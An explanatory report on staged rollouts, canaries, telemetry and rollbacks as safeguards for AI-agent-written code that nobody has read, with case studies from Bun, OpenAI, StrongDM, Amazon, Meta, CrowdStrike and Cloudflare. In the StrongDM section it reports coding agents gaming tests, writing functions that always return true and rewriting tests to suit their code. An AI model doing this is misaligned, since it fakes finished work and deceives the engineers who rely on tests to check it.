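# Staged rollout and production telemetry as safeguards for code no human has read

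## How code reaches users without being read

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, edits a program's files, runs the program's tests and returns a finished change. Agents now produce changes faster than people can read them, and some of those changes go live as unread code, meaning code that no person has read closely enough to explain what it does.

The remaining safeguards act after the code has been merged into the main program. Operators give the new version to a few machines or users first, compare it with the old one, monitor the measurements, and disable or reverse changes that cause problems. Large internet companies originally built these safeguards for code that people wrote and reviewed, and the best-known failures have no reported connection with AI. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's six-hour outage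 of October 2021, which began with a routine network configuration change, and the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Outages like these provide evidence about the safeguards but little about the quality of AI-written code.

### From the agent to the merge

Suppose an online shop requests a delivery price from a carrier's server at every checkout. This is slow, so an engineer asks an agent to speed it up. The agent adds a cache, which stores each fetched price and reuses it for the next customer with the same postcode and parcel weight. The agent writes tests for the new code, runs them, fixes what fails, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared main copy of the code.

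The pull request sets off a larger round of automated tests. Unit tests check single functions, integration tests check several parts working together, and benchmarks measure speed. After these tests, a human colleague who had not written the change used to read it, ask questions and approve it before anyone merged it, that is, added it to the main copy. A careful reader might have noticed that the cache never deletes a stored price, whereas a test that tries a dozen addresses would pass whether or not the cache deleted prices.

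The coding agent has displaced not only the reviewer but also the author, who had to think through the code while typing it. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, estimates in round numbers that a developer who once wrote 200 lines in a day and understood each decision may now generate 5,000 in an hour.

### From the merge to the user

Merged code is not yet running anywhere. Deployment installs it on live machines, and release makes its behaviour available to users. The two can happen at the same moment or months apart. The shop can separate them with a feature flag, a setting the program reads while running to determine whether to use a piece of code, and for whom. With the flag off, the cache is on every server but affects no customer. A kill switch is a flag built to turn off a behaviour quickly in an emergency.

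Cautious operators deploy by staged rollout, sending the change to successively larger groups of machines or users, with a check before each step. The first small group is called the canary, and the operators watch it for signs of harm. They compare it with a control group of similar machines or users still on the old version. The wait between steps, during which problems may appear, is the bake time. Staged rollout limits the blast radius, which is the share of machines, users or data that a faulty change can harm before someone stops it. If the cache goes to one server in a hundred and crashes at once, about one checkout in a hundred fails.

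Judging a rollout depends on telemetry, which is the measurements, event records and request traces that running software sends back to its operators. A health check is an automatic rule that uses these measurements to pass or fail a rollout step. A simple check might fail any version that pushes a server's memory use above 90 percent. According to KL and colleagues, every code and configuration change at Meta must pass through a system of such checks. When a check fails, most of the company's production pipelines perform a rollback, which returns the live system to an earlier version of its code or configuration. Others pause and call the engineer on duty.

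The shop's cache could well pass the canary check, because its memory use grows only a little with each new postcode, and after an hour of bake time the canary still looks like the control group. Some days later the servers run out of memory. A regression is something that used to work until a change broke it. KL and colleagues distinguish loud regressions, such as crashes and error spikes, from slow burns, which appear only after hours of traffic. A rollout cannot wait for every slow burn to appear, because other changes are queuing behind it.

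The cache has a second fault, which more bake time would hardly help catch. Stored prices never expire, so every price is correct until the carrier changes its tariff. This is a latent defect, a fault in the live system that does nothing until particular conditions arise. By the time the tariff changes, the rollout is long over and every server has the code.

### What the tests leave over

KL and colleagues write that pre-merge tests catch a large fraction of defects but leave a "non-trivial residue" that appears only under production load, with production data and against production dependencies (the other services that a program calls).

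Meta tries to copy those conditions. Before a change reaches production, many services run it on a separate tier of machines that receives shadow traffic, a copy of what real users are sending. According to the paper, this tier cannot match production perfectly because scale, hardware mix and the load on downstream services are difficult to reproduce. A full copy of a live system would have to be as large as the original. It would also have to call the same outside services, but a copied request to charge a credit card must not reach the bank, so the test has to imitate that last step. Real data is also hard to imitate, because testers can only write tests for odd cases they have thought of, and users produce others.

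The paper does not establish how many serious faults get past earlier tests. The authors, who built the system, report that Meta's checks prevent a "significant number" of serious incidents each year from changes that had passed every earlier test, but they give no count. For a count, one has to look at a single project.

### Three teams and what they used in place of reading

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, moved all of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines. The port took eleven days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude at a time, and the merged change added just over a million lines. To read all of those lines in eleven days, a person would have had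 to read more than sixty a minute without sleeping.

Sumner relied on two substitutes for reading the code. The first was what he calls adversarial review, in which at least two other instances of Claude examined each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and he told them to assume it was wrong. When the same kind of mistake kept recurring, he rewrote the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. The second was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it ran unchanged against the new version. Sumner merged only when the entire suite passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running.

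Bun is only partly an example of unread code, because Sumner read "a lot of the code" himself, with the Zig and the Rust side by side. The port was also close to a line-by-line translation, so people who knew the old code could find their way around the new code. Most agent-written software isn't translated from an original that people already know.

Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the port had placed a necessary operation inside a Rust check that the compiler removes from release builds. Debug builds worked, but live reloading of some web pages broke in release builds. In another, a placeholder value left over from the port cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed when real projects reached that limit. The second is a typical example of the residue, because only a project of realistic size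 triggers it.

Sumner remarks that "Merging into main isn't a versioned release", and the dates bear him out. He merged on 14 May. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the Rust version from 17 June, and the programmer Willison (2026) confirmed this independently in July by finding the names of Rust source files inside his own installed copy. Prisma, which runs a hosting service, put a pre-release build into production and compared it with the old version on a known memory leak: the old one passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions, while the new one stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096. The stable version, which jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, announced, came out only on 20 August. That makes fourteen weeks between merge and general release, with live use for much of the time. (Bun's developers call their pre-release build "canary" too, but users choose to install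 it. The canary of a staged rollout is a group that the operator picks.)

Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model that did the work, so Sumner has an interest in making the work look good. The list of 19 regressions is easier to trust because it doesn't help his employer.

OpenAI went further and built an internal product from scratch with no human-written code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that over five months, a team that grew from three to seven engineers merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached about a million lines. People may review a pull request, but "aren't required to". The agent that wrote the change requests reviews from other agents, revises the change until they approve it, and often merges it as well. Automatic rules reject code that breaks the prescribed architecture. Agents can also start the application, operate it as a user would, query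 its logs, and record separate videos of a bug and its fix. Background agents propose clean-up changes, most of which take under a minute to review and then merge automatically.

The agents' review is less strict than it sounds. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo explains that the writing agent at first gave in to every comment, so some changes never settled, and that his team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging. People now do most of their reading after the merge, on a sample of the code, to find out where the agents struggle. A person still cuts the release branch (the copy of the code that will go out), and a person must approve a smoke test, a brief trial of the finished application, before anyone distributes it. That is workable for a desktop application with hundreds of internal users. Lopopolo writes that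 such loose checks before merging would be irresponsible for a team with low output, and he warns against assuming that the agents' autonomy will carry over to other codebases.

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives two rules for his AI team at StrongDM, formed in July 2025: people must not write the code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Ordinary tests soon proved inadequate because agents found shortcuts, such as a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. Agents that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to suit their code. The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what a user sets out to do from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the score, called satisfaction, is the fraction of observed runs that would probably satisfy the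 user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of Okta, Slack, Jira and other outside services.

Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes visiting the team in October 2025 and seeing the imitations at work. As he understood it, the agents built them largely from each service's public documentation. The imitations are useful because they let the team rehearse failures that would be dangerous to provoke in the real service. But an imitation built this way will mostly reproduce documented behavior, so the residue that Meta's engineers describe remains. The product itself surprised Willison, because it managed user permissions across connected services. A fault there could give the wrong person access, and a rollback would not undo what that person had already seen. McCarthy gives no figures for defects in live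 use, so his account shows that the practice exists but not how well it works.

### Read, approved or never opened

These teams are early adopters, and two of the three belong to companies that sell coding models. Elsewhere, teams usually ship unread code less deliberately. In *Code review is theater now*, written from the perspective of a company that sells deployment tools, Bristowe describes a reviewer who opens the pull request, looks it over, types "LGTM" (looks good to me) and clicks the button. He argues that splitting a 40,000-line change into 4,000 small ones doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer can read every piece and still miss whether it was the right change to make.

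People often conflate three ways that code reaches users. In the first, someone has read the code and could explain it to a colleague, whether a person or an agent wrote it. In the second, someone approved it after a glance. In the third, nobody opened it. The first two both appear in the project's records as an approval with a name beside it, so the second is hard to count. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a vendor-sponsored survey in which only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Approvals from the other 74 percent may still reflect honest effort, but they don't guarantee that anyone can explain the code when it fails.

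By the definition at the start, code is unread if someone only glanced at it or if nobody opened it. A glance can lead everyone to believe that someone read the change. When nobody has opened it, its owners at least know it is unchecked and can plan for that, as OpenAI's team did with its smoke test.

People find out what unread code of either kind does once it is running in production. Ben Sigelman, a co-creator of the telemetry standard OpenTelemetry, argues in RunLLM's *The Code Nobody Read Is Already in Production* that this is unavoidable because no one can ever simulate the production workload. Bun's developers learned of their filename limit because other people's projects ran into it. That fault did little harm, since the crash made it obvious and the repair was quick. If the shop charged last year's delivery prices, neither the shop nor its customers would get such a signal. What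 can engineers learn about a change only by running it on users, and how much harm can it do to those users before the engineers learn it?

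## Staged rollout: sending a change to a few machines first

CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, used to run its order service in a single region of a cloud provider, and each new version quickly received all customer traffic. According to CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, bad deployments triggered well over 75 percent of its outages, and finding the faulty version and rolling it back could take more than an hour. A staged rollout exposes fewer customers to such a fault, but the release takes longer.

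### One change on its way to everyone

Amazon has published an unusually detailed account of how it rolls out changes, written in June 2020 by Clare Liguori, an engineer at its cloud business, AWS. AWS (2021) later attached the account to comments for NIST, the US standards agency. Suppose the online shop's delivery-price cache went through Amazon's pipeline.

The cache would first go to a test environment that resembles production as closely as possible and has the same alarms. Meta sends copied user traffic to its test tier, whereas Amazon relies mainly on scripts that imitate customers around the clock. The pipeline installs the new version on one machine and runs it alongside the old version for perhaps 30 minutes or an hour to check whether the two work together.

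The pipeline next deploys to a production region with few requests. It starts with a canary called "one box", a single virtual machine or container that typically serves at most ten percent of the region's requests. The bake time is at least an hour, and it can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because the new code might get very little use in an hour at four in the morning. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline restores the old version without waiting for a person. Otherwise it replaces the remaining machines, usually no more than a third at a time, and finishes one Availability Zone (a separately built part of the region) before it starts the next. It then waits at least 12 hours.

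The second wave goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use all of the new code. Later waves cover several regions in parallel. In Liguori's example, they cover three regions, then up to twelve, then the rest, and the pipeline waits at least two to four hours after each wave. The change reaches every region in four or five business days, although the minimum waits total little more than one day. The rest of the time consists partly of extra waits within each wave and partly of nights and weekends, when the pipeline starts no new deployments because on-call engineers take longer to respond.

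Other operators' schedules range from minutes to weeks. Google Cloud publishes a guide to its change process. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) gives three rollout speeds for the Microsoft network that carries traffic between users and Microsoft customers' applications. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool that runs more than 30,000 deployment pipelines at Meta.

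| What goes out | Schedule | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical Amazon service | 4 to 5 business days | AWS |
| Typical Google Cloud service | About a week, with no new wave outside business hours | Google Cloud |
| Azure Front Door, service code | 2 to 3 weeks | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Azure Front Door, security data | Daily updates, each with over 12 hours of baking | Tiwari and colleagues |
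| Azure Front Door, customer settings | 5 to 10 minutes before October 2025, about 45 minutes afterwards | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Meta, a basic storage service | 2 to 3 days in more than 20 phases, baking for an hour each at first and 10 minutes later | Grubic and colleagues |
| Meta, a background program on every machine | 43 phases, sometimes more than a week | Grubic and colleagues |

Customers of Azure Front Door expect a changed setting to take effect worldwide within minutes. Before two outages in October 2025, changes passed through several stages with a health check at each, but a stage could last only a few minutes. Microsoft slowed the process after the outages. Meta deploys a new version of its web platform to more than half a million machines every three hours. The new version goes first to the machines serving employees, then to those serving 2 percent of public traffic, then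 to the rest. The health checks compare the last three minutes with three minutes from before the deployment, so they have little chance of catching a problem that develops slowly.

Amazon and Google Cloud both require a human review before a rollout begins. Amazon's pipeline blocks unreviewed changes, and some of its teams have reviewers use a checklist to confirm that existing monitoring covers the change and that a rollback would work. The two companies' waits of four days or a week apply to code that someone has approved, so a team that drops the review has no reason to assume the same waits are long enough.

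### How many people a fault reaches

The harm done before a halt is a product of three numbers:

people harmed = users × share exposed × probability that an exposed user meets the fault

Suppose the shop has a million customers a day, the new cache makes checkout fail for the one order in twenty that ships in two parcels, and the operators take a day to notice. A first step of 1 percent exposes 10,000 customers to the fault and harms 500 of them. A first step of 10 percent harms 5,000, and a release without staging harms 50,000.

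Operators often take longer to notice a problem in the smaller canary, which this comparison leaves out. If the alarm goes off only after 500 failed checkouts, the 10 percent canary triggers it in about two and a half hours and the 1 percent canary in about a day. Either way 500 checkouts fail, and the smaller step only delays the alarm by most of a day. A small first step reduces the number of people affected when the delay is fixed, for example when the engineer on duty needs 20 minutes to respond or when memory takes six hours to fill.

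A larger canary is more likely to catch rare faults. If a fault hits one customer in 100,000, a day at 1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of producing no cases. A day at 10 percent has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one, though a single failure may not set off an alarm. If the fault reaches full rollout, it will hit about ten customers a day, which is serious if they lose their accounts but not if they only have to reload a page.

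A common compromise at Meta is to update 1 percent of a service's running copies, then 10 percent, then all of them. Grubic and colleagues analysed three weeks of deployments from spring 2023. Among ordinary services, 5.4 percent of deployments failed while updating machines, and most failures came early, with little or no effect on production. But among multi-phase rollouts, a second cluster of failures came near the end. Some faults, such as slight slowdowns, show only at scale. Grubic and colleagues recommend a middle phase that updates one whole region, so that such faults appear before the last step.

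Developers later reversed or patched only 0.92 percent of the ordinary deployments that finished. The paper treats this figure as an upper bound on missed faults, because developers reversed some deployments for other reasons. It seems to be an upper bound only on the faults that someone noticed, since a wrong delivery price that nobody reported would not be counted.

### Who goes first

The arithmetic treats the exposed users as a fair sample of all users, but operators rarely choose them that way.

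A machine is the easiest unit to roll out to, but a load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers, may send one customer's requests to many machines. If one server in a hundred runs the new version and a visit takes 20 requests, about 18 percent of customers use the new version at least once, although the operator thinks of this as a 1 percent rollout. Added load is also hard to see when only one machine has the change. If the new version queries a shared database twice as often, running it on one server in a hundred adds 1 percent to the database's work, while running it on all of them doubles that work.

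Sending a change to one region first confines any harm to that region. Azure pairs its regions for storing backup copies of data, and it sends a change to one region of a pair before the other. It is hard to find a first group where a failure would do little harm but that still resembles everyone else. A quiet region may have no large customers, which is why Amazon's second wave goes to a busy one. It may also lack the newest hardware. *Advancing safe deployment practices* (del Amo Casado, 2020) describes how Azure deals with both problems. Azure's canary regions offer nearly all of its services and host some outside customers who accepted an invitation. A pilot phase then tries the change on more kinds of hardware, including graphics processors and several generations of ordinary processors. Google Cloud picks early waves that spare most customers but cover as many kinds of use as possible,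 and it adds simulated customers.

Some operators roll a change out by customer, starting with their own staff, as Meta does. Staff are more likely to report a fault than to take their business elsewhere, but they may not be typical customers. The shop's employees might all order to the same few postcodes, with a staff discount, from recent phones.

Choosing users at random and keeping each user on one version gives the fairest comparison with the control group, because the two groups differ only by chance. But a small random sample still usually misses rare cases. For example, a random 1 percent of the shop's customers will include none of its ten largest about nine times in ten.

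### Two versions at once

Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, distinguishes the risk of running new software in the real world from the risk of deploying it. A staged rollout reduces the first risk but increases the second, because two versions run side by side for hours or days.

Suppose the shop's servers share one cache. The old version stores prices in pounds and the new version stores them in pence. A canary server saves a delivery price of £4.99 as 499, an old server reads it, and the customer pays £499. The canary handles only 1 percent of requests, but any customer might receive one of its prices. The control group also overcharges customers, which makes its comparison with the canary unreliable. Rolling back the canary leaves the bad prices in the cache.

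*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 real failures during upgrades of software running on many machines. edwardzcn's reading notes on the paper attribute 63 percent of them to incompatible interaction between versions and 33 percent to faults in the upgrade operation itself. According to sliu583's notes on the talk presenting the paper, the damage can last, and a simple rollback may not repair it. Because the study covers only failures, it cannot show how often upgrades go wrong, but it does show that incompatibility between versions is common among those that do.

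Researchers are still finding new upgrade bugs in storage systems, where each version has to read data that the previous one wrote. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for mismatched data formats during upgrades. Of the bugs it detected, six crashed the whole cluster of machines and four lost or corrupted data.

In slides on the 2021 study, asatarin (2022) points out that such bugs are more likely to show up the longer the two versions run together, and advises testers to run them together for as long as possible. In production this is a drawback of slow rollouts, because a week of staging allows more time for one version to misread the other's data.

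Meta largely leaves compatibility between versions to the teams that own each service. These teams commonly support both the old and the new way of calling a service until every caller has switched. When a team moves to a new database, the service commonly writes to both databases and reads only from the old one until the move is complete, so a rollback loses no data. Some of Meta's machine-learning models are split across machines because they are too large for one, and combining outputs from different versions of the parts would give wrong answers. Meta therefore updates the same share of the copies of every part together, say 5 percent, and sends them that share of the traffic. These precautions work only if someone knows what the change writes and who else reads it. A team can instruct an agent to follow the same rules, but if nobody reads the code, the team depends on its tests to show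 that the agent followed them.

### When the rollout system fails

The program that carries out a staged rollout can have faults. On 28 September 2020, Microsoft's engineers sent out an update to Azure Active Directory, the service that signs users in to Microsoft's products and many others, intending it for a test ring with no customer data. Updates normally pass through five rings over several days, the second containing only Microsoft's own users. According to the company's explanation, reprinted in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020), a latent defect kept the deployment system from correctly reading where the update should go, so it sent the update to all five rings at once.

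The update crashed the sign-in servers as they started. A first ring would have revealed this fault within minutes, without affecting customers. Instead, only 17 percent of sign-in requests in the Americas succeeded during the incident, compared with 81 percent in Europe.

Monitoring raised the alarm within five minutes. Engineers found the cause and, at 22:02 UTC, 37 minutes after the start, began an automatic rollback. It failed because the same defect had corrupted the records the rollback needed. At 22:47 they began changing the servers' configuration by hand, bypassing the deployment system, and finished at 23:59. Most customers could sign in again by 00:23, almost three hours after the start. The staged rollout and the rollback were not independent safeguards, because both relied on the same records. Microsoft later made it possible to restore the last good copy of those records and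 began to practise rollbacks more often.

Meta's deployment tool has a related weakness. It consists of 360,000 lines of code, including tests, and it deploys itself. If it breaks, it cannot install its own repair, so Meta keeps separate manual tools for that case.

### The price of waiting

Staged rollout also delays repairs. A security fix that takes Amazon's usual four or five business days leaves some regions open to attack for most of that time, and attackers may already know about the vulnerability. Azure can send a fix everywhere at once if the vulnerability is critical enough. Amazon can shorten the bake times in an emergency, but it then requires review by its most experienced engineers, keeps other changes out of the pipeline, and has people watch the deployment. This in effect replaces some of the waiting with closer reading, which is difficult for a team whose agents wrote both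 the original code and the fix.

Leaving a fix undeployed is even worse. Before an outage in 2014, Meta's engineers had found the fault and merged a fix, but two months passed without a deployment. Meta now sends owners of busy services a reminder after 30 days without an update.

Waiting also makes changes pile up. Intercom's *The safety of speed* warns that when a pipeline stays blocked, many small changes merge into one large and riskier one. Suppose the slowest step of the shop's rollout takes a day, so only one set of changes can pass each day. Suppose also that each change has a 1 percent chance of a fault serious enough to force a rollback. With ten changes in each set, the shop rolls back about one set in ten. If agents raise the number to a hundred, it rolls back nearly two sets in three, even though no change is worse than before. Each rollback withdraws dozens of sound changes,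 and someone has to find the faulty one among a hundred that nobody has read.

The shop could run several canaries in parallel, as Meta sometimes does, but each would then get less of the traffic, or together they would take up more of the fleet. It could also shorten the waits. Intercom ships about 180 times a day on a 12-minute deployment cycle, but it expects engineers to be present when their code goes out. Operators are mostly under pressure to go faster. In December 2025, two months after the outages, Microsoft was already working to bring Azure Front Door's 45 minutes back down towards the old figure once it had added more safeguards.

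## Updates sent to everyone at once: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Some changes skip the staged rollout. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to its customers' Windows machines, then withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many of them ran airlines, banks and broadcasters. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports an estimated cost to companies of $5.4 billion.

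Sixteen months later, a faulty file brought down much of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic between customers' websites and their users. Neither company attributes its outage to AI-written code. Both already used staged rollouts for their software, but the files that caused the outages reached live machines by a different route.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each machine to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine.

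CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to the way its engineers describe suspicious behaviour, which is by filling in a kind of form. The blank form, which CrowdStrike calls a template type, has a fixed number of fields and is part of the sensor's code. A completed form gives a pattern for each field to match. CrowdStrike sends completed forms to the sensors in data files, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares them with activity on the machine.

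In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a form for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The form's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values to compare.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, because the sensor did not then inspect the missing value. The developers ran 12 automated test cases chosen to represent normal use, and all 12 had a wildcard in that field. On 5 March the new form passed a stress test, but the test used a completed form designed to match any possible value. CrowdStrike sent out the first real one the same day and three more in April, and all four worked.

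On 19 July it sent two more, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had checked both against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and found nothing wrong, but it had not tested them in the interpreter.

On customers' machines, the interpreter tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It read whatever lay in memory just past the end of the list and treated it as the address of a piece of text. The code checked that the address was not zero, which it wasn't, but the address didn't point to valid memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content, but the interpreter could not recover from this error. A check on the length of the list, which CrowdStrike added six days later, would have prevented the crash.

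### Why people had to repair machines by hand

Replacing the bad file at 05:27 protected machines that had been offline until then, but did much less for those that had already crashed. The sensor starts early in the Windows boot process, so a machine could restart, load the bad file and crash again before downloading the good one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart anyway, preferably on a wired network, because the machine would get online faster and be more likely to download the good file before crashing.

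If that failed, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. For a server in the cloud, an engineer could detach its disk, connect it to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro.

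CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. It reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of its pre-update level by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July. These figures cover all its Windows sensors, including those on machines that had never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service was probably lower. ITPro nonetheless takes the first figure to mean that 97 percent of the affected machines were working again.

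A rollback works only if the machine can still receive it. CrowdStrike's own reversal was quick, and the repairs still took days.

### What a first ring would have changed

If CrowdStrike had sent the file first to 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines, 85,000 would have received it. The file crashed a machine the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, which usually happens soon on a working machine. Almost every machine in the first group would therefore have crashed, and the harm would have depended mainly on the size of that group. Whether CrowdStrike took five minutes or an hour to notice would have mattered little, provided it noticed before the second group received the file.

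The damage would also have depended on how those 85,000 machines were distributed among customers. If CrowdStrike had chosen a random 1 percent of machines, Delta would have had about 400 servers to reset instead of 40,000, and could perhaps have kept flying. If CrowdStrike had chosen whole companies, most airlines would have escaped, but an airline in the first group would have fared as badly as Delta did.

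The number could have been far smaller still if CrowdStrike had first installed the file on its own machines, as it does with new versions of the sensor's code. The file would have crashed those machines and probably never reached a customer. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post-mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way* similarly criticizes CrowdStrike for relying on its validator instead of trying updates on real machines. The outage therefore supports staged rollout, but it equally supports running a change once before sending it to anyone, which takes less effort.

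A first ring would have helped only if its health check counted missing reports as failures, because a machine that crashes at every startup sends no telemetry. Suppose 80,000 of the 85,000 machines had crashed and the other 5,000 had kept running, perhaps because they had an older sensor. A check that looked only for errors in incoming reports would have found none in the 5,000 it received, and the update would have gone to everyone else.

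The right check compares the number of machines reporting with the number that should be. CrowdStrike could make that comparison, because it measured its recovery by comparing the number of sensors online with the number a week earlier, which it said normally varies by about 1 percent. Using the same hour of the previous week also allows for laptops that people switch off at night. Losing even a tenth of the first group would have stood out. The check would still have had to wait longer than a normal restart takes, to avoid counting routine reboots as crashes.

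### The fault that would have remained

Staging the July file would have left the mismatch itself in place. This latent defect had been on customers' machines since 28 February, when CrowdStrike made version 7.11 generally available. That version had gone through a staged rollout, first inside the company and then with early adopters. It passed because nobody yet had a form that used the 21st field, and the 142 days of live use that followed did not reveal the mismatch either.

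CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for sending the July file straight to production: the March stress test, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier forms. But the earlier forms all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so their success did not show what would happen without one.

With a staged rollout, CrowdStrike would have learned of the problem from a small number of crashes, but an engineer would still have had to work out the cause. The repairs required knowledge of the code. CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply 21 values, made the interpreter check the length of the list, and added a check during the build that the two counts agree. In the meantime, it restricted the validator to accept only wildcards in the 21st field. A team that only replaced the failed file could have hit the same fault the next time somebody used that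 field.

### Configuration as a way around the rollout

CrowdStrike staged its sensor code but not its data files, whose contents it called Rapid Response Content. In its root cause analysis, it justified the difference by writing that "Rapid Response Content is configuration data; it is not code". Customers could keep their machines one or two versions behind the latest sensor as a precaution, but that setting did not apply to the data files, and any sensor version from 7.11 onwards crashed.

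Microsoft's certification of the sensor had a similar gap. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of the sensor for extensive testing, along with the latest data files. Files it sends to certified sensors later were not part of that testing.

The distinction between code and configuration is a poor guide to risk. The file contained only fields and patterns, so it was reasonable to call it configuration, but those patterns determined what the interpreter did next inside the kernel. The online shop from the earlier sections could have the same problem if its delivery-price cache read its maximum size from a settings file. Raising the limit from ten thousand prices to ten million would change one line and no code, yet the servers would run out of memory just as they would after a faulty code change. If the shop stages code but applies settings everywhere at once, a coding agent can also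 bypass the canary unintentionally by putting the new behaviour in the settings.

Companies keep a fast route for urgent changes, such as a way to detect a new kind of attack. CrowdStrike described the purpose of its July file as gathering telemetry on "possible novel threat techniques". The file was not an emergency response, and delaying it by an hour would have done little harm. Azure Front Door stages even its daily security data, so frequent security updates can be staged, at least for some kinds of protection.

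### Cloudflare's file

Cloudflare's Bot Management service scores every request by how likely it is to have come from a program rather than a person. A machine-learning model calculates the score from a list of traits called features. Because bot operators keep changing their tactics, Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed permissions in the database from which it generated the feature file, according to the account it published that day (Cloudflare, 2025). The change was part of an effort to make the database safer, and it let users see details of a second, underlying set of tables. The query behind the file selected columns by table name without specifying a database. It had previously returned each column once, but now it also returned the columns of the underlying tables,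 which filled the file with duplicates.

The program that handled customers' traffic accepted at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that Cloudflare was using. The company says the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the number. The program stopped with an error when it tried to load the oversized file, because its code did not handle a failed load. It could have kept the previous file instead. Visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

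Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually across the machines of its database cluster. This did not limit how much of the network was exposed, because any of those machines could generate the file sent to the whole network. If a tenth of them had the new permissions, each new file had roughly a one in ten chance of being bad, so the whole network was exposed intermittently. Rolling out the file itself in stages would have limited the exposure to a small part of the network, though that part would have been exposed continuously.

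This made the fault harder to find. The network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. A bad release doesn't usually behave this way, so engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, went down too by coincidence. Eventually every database machine had the new permissions, so all the files were bad and the network stayed down.

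| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing program, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the generation of new files |
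| 14:30 | An older file is in place everywhere and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare detected the outage in three minutes and took about two hours to diagnose it. Once the engineers knew which file to replace, they restored most traffic in less than an hour. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

A staged rollout of the file itself would probably have caught Cloudflare's fault faster than CrowdStrike's, because the failing machines still answered requests with server errors, which are easy to count. However, some customers were still on an older version of the traffic-handling program, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero, marking it as a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away real people. A check that counted only server errors would have missed the fault if the first group had contained only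 machines running the older version.

A file that changes every five minutes is also awkward to roll out in stages. If Cloudflare monitored each version for an hour before releasing it everywhere, twelve versions would be partway through rollout at once, unless it skipped some or released them less often.

### Code Orange

On 5 December 2025, another instantly deployed configuration change caused a Cloudflare outage of about 25 minutes. Two weeks later, *Code Orange* (Cloudflare, 2025) announced a programme that took priority over all the company's other work. Cloudflare had already been releasing new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. It could also reverse a bad release automatically. Its configuration system had none of these safeguards and sent changes to 90 percent of its servers within seconds.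 Cloudflare conceded that such speed is "rarely necessary".

Cloudflare planned to put configuration through the same staged process as software by the end of March 2026. It also wanted its programs to keep running when they received bad input, and its engineers to have access to their repair tools during an outage. In November, its own security controls had locked some engineers out of those tools. Customers also had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page depended on a service that was down.

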